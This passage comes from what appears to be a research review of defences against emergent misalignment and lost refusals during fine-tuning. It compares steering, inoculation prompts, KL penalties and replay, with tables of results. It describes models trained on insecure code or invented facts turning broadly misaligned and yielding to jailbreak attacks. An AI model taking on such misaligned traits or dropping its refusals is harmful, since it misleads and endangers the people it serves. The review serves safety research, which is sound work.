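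Neutral substitutes offered little protection, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place and neutral prompts left 95%. Steering and inoculation are therefore better tests of a trait shift than replay or a KL penalty, because their success depends on which trait they target. But in this experiment the training answers openly displayed the measured trait, so the results show how to keep a model from learning a trait but not how learning one trait leads it to acquire another.

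Grant and colleagues also found that unprotected training pushed the activations further along the evil vector. Steering reversed this push, while inoculation reduced it almost to zero. Forcing the push in one direction or the other changed how much of the trait the model learned, so the push is part of the mechanism. It isn't the whole mechanism, because removing the push from the training signal only weakened steering's protection and left inoculation's intact.

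The difference matters when a model already has the trait. In one test, a model that was already very evil was trained on more evil data. Steering left its score 61.0 points lower than unprotected training did, while inoculation left it only 0.7 points lower. A single fixed prompt protects better than the rotating set of three used in that comparison, but even single prompts reduced existing traits much less than steering did.

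### Both kinds of remedy against emergent misalignment

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for both causes on the same side effect, misalignment on unrelated questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They also measured whether the model still learned the harmful task, since a remedy that prevents all learning would be useless.

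They also trained models on OpSwap, a harmless task in which the model simplifies algebraic expressions whose operators have swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The task tests whether a remedy stops a model from learning something very different from what it knows.

The first three columns of the table average the results for the four harmful datasets. The last column averages the three OpSwap levels with swapped meanings. All figures are percentages.

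| Added to training | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, trained field | Incoherent, unrelated questions | OpSwap, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 34.0 |
| Evil persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 35.6 |
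| Random helpful answers | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 33.9 |
| Selected helpful answers | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 35.7 |

The KL penalty removed most of the misalignment, although it isn't specific to character. It also roughly halved the harmful behaviour in the trained field and prevented the model from learning the swapped operators at all. Kaczér and colleagues found no such interference with learning when the task was answering questions in Faroese, so the penalty doesn't prevent all learning of unfamiliar material. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty, so its protection may not last.

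In fine-tuning on insecure code, the penalty reduced misalignment on unrelated questions from 4.0% to 0.4% but reduced the trained behaviour only from 51.6% to 25.7%, so it did more than slow all learning equally. Early stopping can similarly keep much of the skill while avoiding most of the misalignment.

LDIFS, which penalizes changes in activations, had no effect on misalignment, even though Learning without Forgetting, which applies a similar penalty, worked well in Alssum and colleagues' mathematics experiment. LDIFS also had no visible effect on learning the harmful task, so the penalty may have been too weak at the chosen strength to do anything. The result therefore doesn't establish that this kind of penalty prevents forgetting but not trait shifts.

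Persona vectors gave the clearest support for a trait shift. After training on insecure code with the evil vector added, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 0.1% of the time. It still learned the trained behaviour almost as well as it did without the vector (51.3% against 51.6%), so learning to write insecure code evidently doesn't require a broad change of character. But on bad legal advice, the vector also cut harmful answers in the trained field, from 22.7% to 3.9%. Giving harmful advice may be so close to being malicious that blocking malice also blocks the advice.

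Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on school mathematics raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38.3%, and at a fifth of that strength the model still didn't improve. A likely reason is that the model wrote its training answers with the vector active, so it learned to solve problems in that state but was tested without the vector. With the KL penalty, accuracy reached 87.7%, slightly below ordinary training. Inoculation and mixing in helpful answers didn't lower accuracy.

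Inoculation was less effective against misalignment here than in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Kaczér and colleagues report that it worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model, so model size may matter. The prompt may also have been a poor match for the data. A small model told to be evil will probably write openly evil answers, so the prompt may do little to make subtly bad advice less surprising to it.

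### Which examples to mix in

Mixing in helpful answers gave the best overall results, with only 5% extra data. Kaczér and colleagues selected these answers by comparing an aligned model with several that they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. If L is the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives an answer, the score is

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

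where ε here is a small number that keeps the score from becoming huge when L_aligned is close to zero. A high score means that the misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned one does. The highest scores therefore go to answers that are strong evidence of a careful character.

Many of the top answers were refusals. With the refusals included, the selected data left 2.3% of answers misaligned, no better than a random selection. Removing them lowered the figure to 1.0%. If emergent misalignment were mainly a loss of refusals, removing them from the data should have weakened the remedy. But each figure comes from one run per dataset, and replaying helpful answers could also preserve other behaviors learned in post-training, such as giving accurate advice.

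The two explanations may differ more on what a developer should replay than on whether to use replay. Refusals protect against harmful compliance, while ordinary helpful answers seem to work better against a change of character. Stored refusals matter more when the new data may contain harmful answers. In Alssum and colleagues' mathematics runs, both Dark Experience Replay and Learning without Forgetting kept unsafe answers below 3% when a tenth of the data was harmful. When a fifth was harmful, unsafe answers reached 3.5% with Dark Experience Replay and 55.6% with Learning without Forgetting.

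### Persona steering against lost refusals

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) comes closest to testing the opposite case, in which a remedy for trait shift is applied to lost refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained three models on answers that either flattered the user or invented facts, with and without the matching persona vector.

Training on invented facts did far more damage to refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 61.0% of attacks succeeded afterwards, compared with 8.2% after training on flattery. Steering along the hallucination vector, at the highest strength tested, reduced the success rate a great deal:

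| Model | Attacks that succeed, no steering | Attacks that succeed, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

But the models kept inventing facts. Most of the safety improvement came at strengths where they still scored above 96% for hallucination, and coherence and general knowledge hardly changed.

Steering may have protected refusals because the hallucination vector also represents a readiness to answer everything. A model declines to answer both when it admits it doesn't know something and when it refuses a harmful request. Training on invented facts might therefore teach it never to decline, and steering might remove the pressure to learn that. If so, the loss of refusals would be a correlated trait shift. But Tang and colleagues didn't compare the vector with a random one, so some other effect of steering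 during training could also have protected the refusals.

Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, but compliance with unsafe prompts fell on another. On that second benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B's compliance rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who steers against one trait therefore needs to check refusals separately, even if the target trait and general ability look fine. Every figure comes from a single run.

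Invented facts don't count as harmless training data either. Testing inoculation on harmless data would be cleaner, but the main inoculation experiments don't include such a test. Tan and colleagues applied inoculation to emergent misalignment, hidden triggers and traits passed on through unrelated data. Kaczér and colleagues used it with harmless tasks, but for those tasks they reported only how well the model learned them.

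A test of the two explanations could fine-tune the model on harmless data with a prompt telling it to comply with every request. If harmless training weakens refusals by making the model more obedient, this prompt should preserve refusals better than a neutral one. If training disrupts whatever supports refusal, the two prompts should preserve refusals about equally well.

### Choosing a remedy

Someone about to fine-tune a model can find out which kind of remedy to try with a few extra training runs:

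1. Score the starting model on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and open questions unrelated to the training data. Include at least one ability that the data don't exercise.
2. Fine-tune one copy on the intended data and another on neutral data of the same form and length but on a different subject. Fine-tune a third on a matched control, with the same prompts as the intended data but sound answers. Keep the settings identical, and repeat each run with another random seed.
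3. Compare the side effects. Changes that all three copies share probably come from training as such, while changes that appear only with the intended data come from its answers.
4. Choose a remedy from the table below, run the fine-tune again and repeat the tests.

Kaczér and colleagues' results illustrate the comparison, although their study had no neutral run. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on insecure code raised this to 4.01%, but secure code also raised it to 1.34%, so about a third of the increase didn't depend on the code being insecure. The rate was 19.75% after training on bad medical advice and zero after training on good medical advice. Content mattered in both cases, but a developer who looked only at the insecure-code model would overestimate the effect of content.

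| Result of the comparison | What to try first |
|---|---|
| All three copies lose refusals or other abilities | The lowest learning rate that still teaches the task, then replay. For lost refusals, include both refusals and helpful answers to suspicious-looking requests |
| Only the intended data change the model's character | Correct or reframe the examples if the task allows it. Otherwise, add selected helpful answers or an inoculation prompt that describes the unwanted trait |
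| The model already had the unwanted trait | Preventative steering, if the training is supervised and the developer can change the model's activations |
| Both refusals and character get worse | Replay with refusals and ordinary helpful answers, followed by inoculation if the change of character remains |

The comparison alone can't establish the cause, because forgetting can also depend on content. If a remedy from one row fails, it makes sense to try one from another row.

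Many customers' data are already harmless, so there are no bad answers to correct for the matched control. The control can instead use the starting model's own answers to the same prompts. If training on those answers avoids the damage and they are good enough for the task, the developer can use them.

A remedy can hide a trait without removing it, so the final tests should include prompts that resemble the training data. After inoculation, the tests should also include system prompts similar to the one used in training. After replay, the developer should check that the model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.
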